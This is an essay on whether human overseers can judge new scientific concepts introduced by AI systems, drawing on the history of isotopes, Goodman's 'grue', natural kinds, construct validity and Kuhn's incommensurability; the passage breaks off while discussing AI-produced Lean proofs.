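# Can Human Overseers Evaluate Scientific Concepts That an AI Introduces?

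## What it means for a concept to lie outside an existing ontology

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. Most of it deals with answers that are hard to check, such as a long proof or a large program. A different difficulty arises when an AI system explains a result with a category that no human science has. Its overseers then have to judge the category as well as the result, and they can start only from their own concepts. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Carter warns that AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, and he expects this difficulty to define the next era of science.

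A concept is a way of sorting things, plus the inferences that the sorting supports. Someone who has the concept of an acid can pick out acids and knows roughly what they will do to limestone. An ontology is the set of categories and relations that a person, a science or an AI system uses to describe the world. A kind is a category, such as copper, whose members share properties reliably enough that people can infer some of them from others. Things bought on a Tuesday are not a kind. An overseer is the person or body responsible for judging an AI system's output and deciding whether to rely on it, such as a drug regulator or a journal's editors. A concept is new if the overseers' science had no category for it when the AI proposed it, so whether a concept is new depends on the community and the date.

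Adding to an ontology is different from adding a fact. The University of Chicago essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* illustrates the difference with dogs. Someone who comes to believe that Fido exists adds an entity to an existing category, whereas someone who concludes that there are no dogs, or that dogs have a quite different basic structure from the one everybody assumed, changes the categories.

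Evaluating a new concept is a different task for an overseer than checking a claim that uses existing ones. Suppose an AI reports that a certain alloy melts at 900 °C. The overseer knows what would make that true and can send a sample to a laboratory. Now suppose the AI reports that some alloys form a class, K, and that K-alloys resist fatigue. The laboratory can still test whether the samples labelled K resist fatigue. But even if they do, the overseer would not know whether K is one kind of alloy or several, whether it exists outside the samples tested, or whether metallurgists should start using the concept.

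### The isotope, three years early

In 1910, chemists distinguished elements by atomic weight. They thought each element had a single weight, and they ordered the periodic table by weight, with a few exceptions. But research on radioactivity had turned up dozens of short-lived substances, some of which chemists could not separate from one another by any method they had.

The answer came in 1913 with the displacement law. An atom that emits an alpha particle becomes an atom of the element two places to the left in the periodic table, and an atom that emits a beta particle moves one place to the right. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated history, credits Kasimir Fajans with publishing the law slightly before Frederick Soddy. In *Intra-atomic Charge*, a letter to *Nature*, Soddy (1913) pointed out that one alpha and two beta emissions, in any order, return an atom to its original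 place in the table, four units of mass lighter. The first and last substances have the same chemistry but different weights, and Soddy called such substances isotopes. The older scheme could not include isotopes because it treated substances with different weights as different elements. The older usage persisted even in one of Soddy's own accounts of the law, where he counted more than forty "distinct elements" in ten places of the table.

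If an oracle had given the concept to a chemist in 1910, the chemist could have tested much of it piece by piece. One test was to mix two of the substances and try to separate them again. Alexander Fleck did this for one member of the decay series after another, and a first-hand retrospective in Scientific American says that his results prepared the way for the 1913 law. The chemist could also have timed the decay of each substance and found different rates, or weighed lead from radioactive ores using the methods of the day. When chemists did weigh this lead in 1914, they found that its atomic weight differed from that of ordinary lead.

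None of this would have compelled a chemist to accept the concept. A failed separation can mean that two substances are one element, or that the chemist needs a better method. Experience favoured the second explanation, since chemists had taken didymium for an element for about four decades before Carl Auer von Welsbach split it in two in 1885. The chemist also could not have checked why an element is defined by its place in the periodic table rather than by its weight, because the reason is the electric charge of the nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford did not propose until 1911. A careful chemist could therefore have confirmed everything the concept implied about separation, decay and weight and still, by the standards of 1910, have had good grounds for refusing to use the word.

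Even after chemists accepted the concept of isotopes, they did not use it in one fixed way. Thornton and Burdette observe in *The straight dope on isotopes* that chemists have since treated isotopes as chemically identical or chemically distinct, depending on what they needed and what technology allowed.

### Four grades of newness

The concept of an isotope was new in a strong sense. Much of what is called new in science is less so, and the overseer's problem depends on how new the concept is.

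Recombination is the lowest level, where someone joins known concepts in a way that others in the field might well have tried next. An overseer can judge the result using concepts they already have.

One step up is an idea that people were unlikely to think of but can understand at once. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for such ideas. The team broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms". One model scores how plausibly a set of atoms belongs together in a paper, and another scores whether any existing group of researchers is well placed to combine them. The system scores all 3.35 million possible triples of atoms and ranks highest those that are plausible and that nobody is well placed to propose. To test the method, the team trained it on material from before 2025 and looked for combinations that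 appeared in papers the following year. The signal was real but modest. With moderate weight on the second criterion, a shortlist of 10,000 candidates contained 40 of the 1,411 strictly new combinations, about three times what chance would give.

The ideas in this "alien space" count as alien because of who happens to be working in the field, not because their concepts are foreign. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees could read and score them straight away, and Artiles and colleagues say their system can only recombine concepts the literature already contains.

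The isotope belongs to a third grade of concepts, which people can use only after learning new vocabulary and getting some training. A chemist in 1910 would have had to give up a rule about atomic weight, learn the displacement law and practise using it to place substances in the periodic table. Chemistry students now learn the concept in an afternoon, but the chemistry they start from has already been changed by it.

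A more extreme case would be a distinction that no human can grasp. No agreed example exists, and it is hard to say what would count as one, because a person who is failing to learn a concept can't tell whether it is out of reach or just slow to learn. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe a case that could be either. Mario Krenn, a physicist, and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves. They obtained more than a dozen designs that are, in theory, more sensitive than those hundreds of researchers had produced over twenty to thirty years. The team can calculate what each design does, but after half a year of analysis they could not say what general idea makes the designs work. Another half-year or a better teacher might be enough for them to understand it.

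### Whether AI systems introduce such concepts at all

In *Strong Novelty Regained* (2025), Champion reconstructs a philosophical argument, from the work of Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge, that machine learning cannot get far up this scale. The argument is that strong novelty requires a change in how scientists conceptualise phenomena, but designers build existing concepts into a model, for instance through the labels on its training data, so the model will not change those concepts. Champion denies that this conclusion follows. Researchers trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks occur, using the ordinary notion of an aftershock. It scored 0.849, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while existing theory scored 0.583. They then traced nearly all the variation in its predictions to three physical quantities. Although the network was trained with an existing concept, its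 results showed that the theory of how main shocks produce aftershocks needed work.

Champion also argues that conceptual change is only one of five forms of strong novelty. A result can overturn a confident expectation (surprise), narrow the uncertainty about whether an idea is useful (blindness reduction), or make people aware of a truth they had never considered (the elimination of deep ignorance). It can also come from data without relying on the theory that defines the phenomenon. None of these four requires a new concept, which is the important point for oversight. In one of Champion's cases, economists trained a model on mug shots to predict which defendants judges would detain. The model had picked up facial features that no earlier study listed, and lay annotators described two of them in words that any overseer knows, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced".

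Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks language models cannot invent the new language that frontier science needs. He made this argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, published in September 2026, days after OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He accepts that computers make discoveries in closed domains, where the data are clean or the rules fixed, including some that humans could never make. Protein folding is his example. Frontier science is open, because researchers are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. BACON, a 1980s program, supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws, but its makers had given it data that already fitted them. Collins thinks the language in which scientists settle such questions belongs to groups. No single speaker invented English or controls it, and the same is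 true of a specialism's vocabulary.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes fieldwork in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper attacking the standard detector design and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised the paper as a type of anti-relativity work that was out of date. Judgements like these rest on talk inside closed groups of experts, which language models "cannot or do not currently" access.

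That hedge matters because Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues as a continuation of conversation, so a laboratory that lets a model read its messages removes part of the obstacle. If vocabularies come from groups, groups of AI agents might produce them too. Carter reports that some of the agents on Moltbook, a social platform only for AI systems, stopped using English in early 2026, though he considers the site much closer to slop than to science. The argument's larger weakness is that it concerns how a concept becomes established, but an overseer encounters the concept earlier, when a person or an AI proposes it.

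In quantum optics, Krenn's search program looked for ways to produce highly entangled light using two crystals. Each crystal was supposed to yield three-dimensional entanglement, so the team expected a maximum of nine dimensions (three times three), but the program returned a design that reached ten. When the physicists examined the design, they found an extra event in which the crystals fire together and the paths of the photons overlap. They named the principle "entanglement by path identity" and applied it to other experiments. The program had no vocabulary for describing its design, so on Collins's terms the people did the science. But they did it because the program had given them a working design that they had expected to be impossible. Part of the technique had been in use elsewhere in optics since 1991, so the case falls somewhere between an unlikely idea and a concept that needs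 new vocabulary.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind is sceptical for a different reason. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he uses a classification of inference that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but he doubts that they can perform abduction. His test case is general relativity. Newton's theory had almost no errors left to correct. Experiments had shown inertial and gravitational mass to agree to about one part in a billion, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. Reducing prediction error would therefore not have led a system to a new theory. Nor could anyone have deduced the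 equivalence of gravity and acceleration, since it was a premise of the new theory. Einstein reached it by imagining what a falling observer would feel, which Zahavy argues a model that knows the world through text cannot do. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

General relativity is an unusual case to generalise from. The concept of the isotope arose in nearly the opposite way. Chemists had forty-odd substances but only ten places for them in the periodic table, and this mismatch pointed to a missing category. An argument from scarce data does not apply to such concepts. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and his thesis concerns language models. Krenn's search program was not a language model, and it had no physical experience of falling.

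The AI proofs of 2026 do not settle the matter, since both men leave proof to the machines. Survey evidence leans towards the sceptics. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (the claim that an effect is absent), whereas human researchers do so more freely. However, the scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, so such a panel would be poor at recognising a sound new category.

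Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in research, argues instead that humans no longer necessarily supply the main creative contribution to a discovery. Krenn and Champion expect many more results that people can confirm without understanding. But the cases they describe from Krenn's own work come from specialised search and design programs, and none involves a language model coining a category that a science then adopted. The evidence so far supports only the claim that AI systems produce results whose explanation requires concepts people lack or had not thought to apply. The University of Chicago essay gives a reason to expect more. It predicts that AI systems will keep something close to human concepts of dogs and chairs but replace those of physics and mathematics, as human scientists have been doing since the Greeks.

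### Four questions for the overseer

An overseer who meets a new concept has four things to find out.

1. Is the concept coherent? Its rules of application must not contradict one another, and they must give the same verdict on the same case.
2. Does it pick out something real? Its members should have more in common than the features that someone used to group them.
3. Do people understand it? Krenn and Champion borrow a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: scientists understand a phenomenon when they can see what a theory of it implies, in outline, without doing the exact calculation.
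4. May they rely on it, for this purpose and at these stakes?

These questions can have different answers for the same concept. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether. They understood the concept, and it was coherent enough to calculate with, but the ether did not exist. Carter notes that doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes for some seventy years without a full account of how it works. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem*, Hila (2026) treats a proof certified by the checking program Lean as the sharpest case of knowledge that people can use without understanding. Such a proof is a verified result, meaning that it has passed a reliable check. It becomes an understood result only when someone can explain it, apply it to new cases and defend it.

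Reliance also depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A laboratory might build one of Krenn's detectors based on the calculations alone, and it would lose money and time if the design failed. A regulator that approved a drug for a disease category no clinician could recognise would be risking other people's health.

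## What separates a real kind from an arbitrary grouping

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts a natural kind, all samples of zinc, with an arbitrary group consisting of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Cars manufactured in Germany form a non-arbitrary group, but one that reflects human interests rather than a division in nature.

An AI system is unlikely to propose anything like the Caesar group, because training pushes it towards categories that predict its data well. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a category can predict all the existing data and still be a bad one. Such a category would pose a harder problem for an overseer.

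### Emeralds and the year 2030

Goodman's example uses an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. The date comes from Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

Suppose that by the end of 2026 gem dealers have examined 1,000 emeralds and found every one green. They conclude that all emeralds are green, and each stone counts as evidence for that. But each stone is also grue, because it is green and someone examined it before 2030. The stones therefore fit the conclusion that all emeralds are grue just as well. The two conclusions differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030. An emerald that a miner digs up in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, but if all emeralds are grue, it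 will be blue and will have been blue in the rock all along.

Examining more emeralds before 2030 doesn't help, because each one fits both conclusions. The usual check in machine learning is to score a system's predictions on data withheld from training, but if all the data come from before 2030, a system that predicts every emerald is grue gets a perfect score. Waiting until 2030 would settle the matter for "grue", but anyone can define a similar word with the date 2040. Any finite set of data fits infinitely many categories that lead to different predictions about the next case.

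According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from experience requires distinguishing projectable predicates from those that are not. A predicate is projectable if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" is projectable and "grue" is not, but the record of examined emeralds doesn't show this.

Goodman argued that "grue", whose definition includes a date, seems more contrived than "green" only because of the language we start from. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green": a green object would be one that is grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined by then. Aaronson compares this to programming in a language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x,y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

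Computer scientists can answer part of this by measuring the complexity of a hypothesis as the length of the shortest program that generates it. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, applies this measure to a grue-like rule that reverses its answer once an observer's record grows past some very large length N. Specifying N takes many bits, so the reversing rule has a longer description than the plain one, which the theory therefore favours. The choice of language also matters less than Goodman's reply suggests. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) sets out the standard result that, for any two languages able to express every computation, the description lengths of a given sequence differ by at most a constant that depends only on the two languages. The constant therefore matters less as the data grow.

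But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and an overseer has limited data. If an AI system's internal language had "grue" built in, the system could describe every emerald seen to date as briefly as people do and still make the wrong prediction for 2031. Philosophers have not settled the puzzle. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) is one recent attempt.

### Words with a record, and properties with a privilege

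Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which is a predicate's record of past use in predictions. People have used "green" to make predictions many times and "grue" almost never. When two hypotheses conflict but fit the evidence equally well, he recommended keeping the one whose predicates are better entrenched.

Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that this record is no easier to interpret than nature. Every time someone in the past called an emerald "green", the stone was also grue, so the history of the word's use doesn't establish which of the two properties speakers were projecting. A well-established term may also fail to name a real kind. Chemists kept treating "phlogisticated air" as a kind until after Lavoisier, and by then the term had a respectable record.

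For an overseer of AI systems, the main problem with entrenchment is that it counts against every new concept. A concept that nobody has used has no record, so an established concept overrides it whenever the two conflict. In 1910, this criterion would have rejected the concept of an isotope because it conflicted with the rule that each element has one atomic weight. Goodman saw this problem and let a new predicate inherit some entrenchment from a broader one. For example, if every known metal has its own melting point, a chemist can measure one sample of a newly found metal and expect the next sample to match. Inheritance helps much less with a concept that redraws the existing categories, since such a concept has little to inherit from.

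In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued that the difference lies in the world, not in language. He held that some properties are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Physics tries to list the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how directly one can define them from those. On this view, people who take "grue" as basic are mistaken about what is simple, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not.

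Lewis's account gives Goodman's puzzle an answer, but an overseer could accept it and be no better at recognising a good category. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that scientists might have a theory that passes every test they can devise and still lack words for the natural properties, with no way of finding out.

### Properties that go together for a reason

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account that is easier to apply, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. He called these kinds homeostatic property clusters. Robins, for example, share a plumage, a song and a way of building nests. No single trait has to be present in every member, and an albino robin is still a robin even though it lacks the plumage. The traits go together because robins descend from common ancestors and breed with one another, so an ornithologist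 who hears the song can expect that kind of nest. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, reports that philosophers of biology adopted the account enthusiastically because they were the most aware that the older idea, that every kind has an essence, had failed.

"Grue" does badly on this account. Emeralds are green because they contain traces of chromium or vanadium, and those traces have no connection to the date when someone first looks at the stone.

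Boyd (1991) was replying in part to Ian Hacking, who had suggested that property clusters fail one of the traditional conditions on natural kinds. An overseer can leave that dispute alone, because oversight depends on whether the inferences work, not on whether the category counts as "natural". Carl Craver raised a more difficult problem in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009). Whether two cases involve the same mechanism depends partly on how finely investigators choose to describe it. Two patients may have the same disease at the level of the organ but different diseases at the level of the gene. Some kinds also have no known mechanism. All electrons have the same mass and charge, and nobody has found a mechanism that makes these properties occur together. Slater drops the mechanism and requires only that the cluster be stable. It seems best, then, for an overseer to treat a mechanism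 as strong evidence of a real kind, but not as a requirement.

Boyd's account gives overseers three tests they can run. The members of a category should share properties that nobody used to group them. Someone should be able to find, or at least look for, whatever causes those properties to occur together. And the grouping should still hold when an experimenter changes the conditions.

Jade fails these tests, although dealers and carvers have long grouped stones under that name because they are tough, polish well and are often green. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Density is a fair first test because it played no part in the original grouping. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, and nephrite about 3.0. After measuring the density of one piece of jadeite, a mineralogist can predict the density of the next, but can't do the same for jade without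 knowing which mineral each piece is.

The search for a mechanism gives the same result. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium whose atoms form single chains, and this structure explains both its density and its optical behaviour. Nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, and its chains are double, so no single structure explains the properties of all jade. Intervention also distinguishes the two stones. When heated strongly, nephrite releases water from its crystal structure, while jadeite contains none. Jadeite and nephrite are therefore each a sound category, and for a mineralogist jade is a name that covers both.

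The experimental test matters most for the kind of mistake an AI system is likely to make. Suppose a system finds a class of chest X-rays whose patients tend to die early, and all the X-rays came from one scanner in a hospital that takes the sickest patients. The patients also share an age range, a set of other illnesses and a typical length of stay, none of which the system had seen, so the class appears to do well on the first test. But if a doctor X-rays the same people on a different machine, they drop out of the class, although nothing about their lungs has changed.

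These tests do not solve Goodman's puzzle. The mineralogist assumes that jadeite will weigh the same in 2031, and an opponent could invent a grue-like version of density. The tests still depend on entrenchment, but it is more useful here because the overseer can rely on the record of old, well-used measurements to test a concept that has no record of its own.

### Kinds for a purpose

A carver might defend "jade" as a kind because it supports a useful inference, that the stone will not shatter when carved into a thin-walled bowl. John Dupré generalized this sort of defense into a position he called promiscuous realism. He argued that there are countless ways to sort the world into kinds and that many of them are equally legitimate. His best-known example is the lily. The botanists' lily group included onions and garlic but left out the calla lily and the canna lily, so it didn't match what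 gardeners call lilies. Philip Kitcher defended a similar pluralism within biology in *Species* (1984). He held that biologists who want to explain how organisms are built may need to divide them into species differently from biologists who want to trace how they evolved.

The standard objection is that this view counts too many groupings as kinds. If any purpose can define a kind, then stones examined before 2030 are a kind for a collector who wants only those. Magnus discusses promiscuous realism in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* called "The menace of triviality".

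Pluralists can answer much of this. People's purposes determine which inferences they need from a category, but not whether those inferences are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Hacking's comparison of two socially constructed categories, only one of which had members. Paediatricians in Denver introduced "child abuse" in 1961, and investigators found real cases. "Satanic ritual abuse" spread in Britain in the 1990s, but an independent commission found no evidence for any of the charges.

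Pluralism implies that overseers should approve a concept for a stated use. A grouping of tumours might predict which patients respond to a drug without giving any information about how the tumours arose. An oncologist could rely on it for prescribing, but a biologist would be wrong to base a theory of cancer on it.

### Accepting a quantity that nobody can observe

Psychologists have had to decide whether to accept new categories without a mechanism to examine, and often without agreement on what would count as a member. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2018) treats as an open question why depression is a legitimate scientific category and hysteria is not. Quantities such as intelligence and anxiety raise the same problem. Nobody can check an anxiety questionnaire against a direct measurement of anxiety, because none exists.

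From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what researchers should establish before they publish a test. Its main innovation was the term "construct validity", which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is a quantity that researchers infer rather than observe. To support one, they state a network of laws that tie it to other constructs and to observable things, and then test the predictions. Cronbach and Meehl called this a nomological network. For anxiety, researchers might predict that scores rise before surgery, fall after a sedative and correlate with poor sleep. If the predictions hold, they support both the construct and the network.

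Cronbach and Meehl used temperature as an illustration. The concept began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. Nothing about a column of mercury suggests hotness, but its readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers got the same readings, and the readings made other regularities sharper, such as the melting points of pure substances. The kinetic theory of gases later explained why. By then people trusted the thermometer over touch, even though touch had been the original standard. This precedent is encouraging for overseers, who can start with a crude concept of their own, use it to accept a better one, and later correct the crude one.

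Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about very different sorts of behaviour than to many about similar behaviour. Twenty questionnaires that agree with one another therefore count for less than agreement between one questionnaire, the response to a sedative and a sleep record. The method's weak point is that a failed prediction has several possible explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor, so someone determined to defend the construct can always blame the experiment.

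Psychologists have had this method since 1955, but Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that few researchers use such networks to quantify construct validity, and concludes that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Overseers of AI systems would have to evaluate concepts they know less well than psychologists know their own, so there is little reason to expect them to do this work unless someone requires it.

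### Measuring whether an AI's vocabulary has grown

In 2026 Wang and Buehler proposed a measure of when an AI system's scientific vocabulary has truly expanded. Any such measure needs a way to separate a new term that does some work from a mere abbreviation, and description length is an obvious candidate. Let L(V) be the number of bits it takes to specify a vocabulary V, and L(D | V) the number it then takes to record the data D. On this criterion a new term t belongs in the vocabulary if

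L(V + t) + L(D | V + t) < L(V) + L(D | V).

Suppose a collection has 1,000 jade stones with five yes-or-no measurements for each, and all the jadeite gives one set of answers while all the nephrite gives the opposite set. Recording every answer takes 5,000 bits. Using the names "jadeite" and "nephrite" takes only 1,010, with ten bits to list the answers for both names and one bit per stone to record which name applies. The name "jade" saves no bits, because it applies to every stone in the collection.

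The criterion therefore detects properties that go together, which matters for whether a kind is real, but it detects them only in the data at hand. The scanner category would pass easily in a hospital's archive. If a language already has either "green" or "grue", the other would fail because adding it would save no bits.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) sets a stricter condition: a new basic term must be useful across a family of problems, not just in one case. This brings the criterion closer to what Cronbach and Meehl wanted from varied predictions. It also fits Aaronson's distinction between the length of one hypothesis in a given language and the number of bits the language needs for an arbitrary hypothesis in a whole class. He thinks the second quantity, unlike the first, may reveal something about a language beyond its choice of basic words. *Beyond Fixed Representations* also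 claims that no current system expands its vocabulary autonomously. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how wide a family of problems one requires.

Whether a concept is new is a separate question, and a measure of this sort can mislead on it because it compares the system's vocabulary after the discovery with its vocabulary before. A system that started without the concept of temperature and arrived at it from gas data would pass with a large saving in bits, although physicists would have learned nothing. To find out whether a term is new to a science, someone has to compare it with the concepts the science already has, including those with other names.

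## Whether a new concept can be tested in the old vocabulary

A mineralogist can show that jade is two minerals because she trusts measurements of density and water content that nobody designed for the purpose. A sceptic might reply that she also had words for everything involved. With a concept that her science had never had, she would not know what to test. The sceptic's argument is short:

1. Overseers can judge only what they can express.
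2. They cannot express a new concept in the terms they have.
3. So they cannot judge a new concept.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and no amount of time or money would help an overseer. Philosophers of science have given serious reasons to believe the premise about expression.

### Why some concepts resist translation

The best of these reasons come from Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science. In 1962 he argued that scientists on opposite sides of a scientific revolution partly talk past each other, because they work on different problems with different concepts and methods. He called their theories incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Mathematicians use the word for lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square, because no unit divides both evenly.

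Many readers took the 1962 claim as an attack on the rationality of science. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, defended a narrower version limited to words for kinds. He held that two kinds cannot share members unless one contains the other. For example, all poodles are dogs, but no dog is a cat. If explorers find an animal that seems to belong to two separate kinds, as the duck-billed platypus did, they have to redraw part of the classification rather than just add a word for the animal.

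Kuhn's astronomical example shows why partly overlapping kinds block translation. Ptolemy's followers, who put the earth at the centre, counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus did the reverse. Both counted Mars as a planet, so the two kinds overlap, but neither contains the other. A Ptolemaic astronomer who said "planets travel around the sun", using his own meaning of "planets", would be claiming that the sun travels around itself.

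The isotope raised the same difficulty, since Soddy's claim could not be stated accurately in the terms of 1910 chemistry. Kuhn also held that people must share categories to communicate well enough to evaluate a claim, which gives some support to the sceptic's premise about judging too.

Paul Feyerabend, who introduced the term "incommensurable" in the same year as Kuhn, thought that rival theories give different meanings to the same observation sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. "Temperature" means one thing in the older science of heat and another in the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. On this view, a prediction from one theory cannot formally contradict a prediction from the other, even if the two use the same words. The argument relies on a view of meaning that many philosophers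 accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Theoretical Terms in Science* describes this view as contextual, since it holds that a scientific term gets its meaning from its place in a theory. If Feyerabend is right, an overseer who tests a new concept in old terms may be testing something other than that concept.

### Testing without a translation

Kuhn did not accept the sceptic's conclusion. He said that people who cannot translate a foreign classification can still learn it, as historians do when they read old texts, and that the process produces "bilinguals, not translators". Chemists learned to use "isotope" without finding an equivalent in the language of 1910. So the sceptic is right that the vocabulary of a given date cannot express the new concept, but the people who use that vocabulary may still be able to learn the concept.

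Kuhn pointed out that bilingualism is a burden, because a bilingual must always remember which community's words are in use. Learning an AI system's concept brings a further difficulty. A historian who learns Aristotle's physics can compare many texts and commentators, but an overseer may be able to learn the concept only from the system that proposed it. The overseer might then apply the concept exactly as the system does, including its mistakes, and agreement between them would be poor evidence that the concept is sound. And if humans cannot learn some concepts, no overseer will become bilingual in them.

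Overseers can still do a lot before they learn the new vocabulary, because two vocabularies can refer to the same objects. Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings but none that matches "mat", so no French sentence is true on exactly the occasions when "the cat sat on the mat" is true. But on each occasion, a French speaker can find a sentence about the same cat and the same piece of matting. Likewise, a Ptolemaic astronomer could identify Mars when a Copernican pointed to it.

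Some philosophers go further and hold that a word can keep its reference while the theory around it changes. On that view, "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry. Kuhn denied this, but an overseer needs only the weaker claim that old words can still pick out particular objects. Whatever an AI system means by K, a metallurgist can refer to "the forty samples that the system labelled K" using only old vocabulary. But the metallurgist can't work out from that description alone how to classify a new sample.

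Feyerabend supplied a case in which shared measurements decided between theories that he considered incommensurable. Tiny particles suspended in water jitter constantly, which is called Brownian motion. In 1905, Albert Einstein used the kinetic theory to predict how far they would drift. The average squared distance from the starting point should grow in proportion to time, so particles should typically drift about twice as far in four minutes as in one. Someone who did not believe in molecules could check this with a microscope and a clock. Feyerabend thought that even "length" and "time" change their meaning between some theories, such as Newton's and Einstein's theories of motion, but the difference is far too small to affect the readings for a speck drifting in water.

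So the premise about judging is false as it stands, because people can test the consequences of a claim they cannot express. Kuhn's own account of evaluation allows for this. Scientists ask whether the existing body of belief or the proposed one serves their work better, and they use the beliefs common to both as the basis for comparison. The sceptic can still make the smaller claim that tests in the old vocabulary test a concept's consequences but not the concept itself. How much that matters depends on what the new term adds to the theory, which logicians can describe exactly.

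### Terms that add nothing and terms that add a prediction

Suppose an AI system defines an alloy as K if and only if its grain is banded and it contains nickel. Metallurgists can then replace "K" in any sentence with its definition. "K-alloys resist fatigue" becomes "banded alloys that contain nickel resist fatigue", which they can test in a laboratory. Logicians call a term defined this way eliminable.

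An eliminable definition also gives a conservative extension of the old theory, meaning that the enlarged theory proves nothing in the old vocabulary that the old theory did not already prove. The definition of K therefore adds no information about banding, nickel or fatigue.

Now suppose that the system gives no definition, only two laws:

- Every banded alloy is K.
- Every K-alloy resists fatigue.

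Together they imply that every banded alloy resists fatigue. If the old theory did not imply this, the extension is not conservative. The claim does not contain the word K, so the laboratory can test it even though nobody can say what K is.

If the system says only that every K-alloy is banded and that every K-alloy contains nickel, no experiment described in the old vocabulary could count for or against these laws. Both would be true if no alloy were K, whatever else were true of alloys. Before paying for experiments, an overseer should ask what the new theory predicts in the old vocabulary that the old theory did not.

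The concept of an isotope contradicted a rule that chemists already held, so it was not an extension of either sort. But chemists could state the disagreement in their existing vocabulary, as a difference in the atomic weight of lead.

In mathematics, a conservative extension can be very useful. Sixteenth-century Italian algebraists had a formula for solving cubic equations. Applied to x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

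x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121),

which looked like nonsense, since no number they knew had a negative square. Rafael Bombelli went ahead and calculated with √−1 as if it were a number. He found that (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121 and (2 − √−1)³ = 2 − √−121. The two cube roots therefore add up to (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1) = 4. Anyone can confirm the answer without knowing where it came from: 4³ is 64, and so is 15 × 4 + 4.

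Mathematicians distrusted these "imaginary" numbers for a long time afterwards. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton showed how to do without them. He replaced a + b√−1 with the pair of real numbers (a, b) and gave a rule for multiplying pairs. Any proof about real numbers that uses imaginary ones can therefore be rewritten without them, though the new proof is longer. A mathematician in 1600 who rejected imaginary numbers could still have accepted 4 as a solution.

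### New concepts inside a machine-checked proof

AI systems have recently produced proofs that put mathematicians in that position. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026. About 45% of them came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay from the Xena Project, a group of mathematicians learning to use Lean. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

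One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a puzzle on a network. A player gives each point one of k labels, and each link has a rule that matches each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, the player can find one quickly by trying each label at one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the problem is far harder when the rules cannot all be satisfied. If k is large enough, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a network where 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from one where at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists had understood every term in this statement for more than twenty years.

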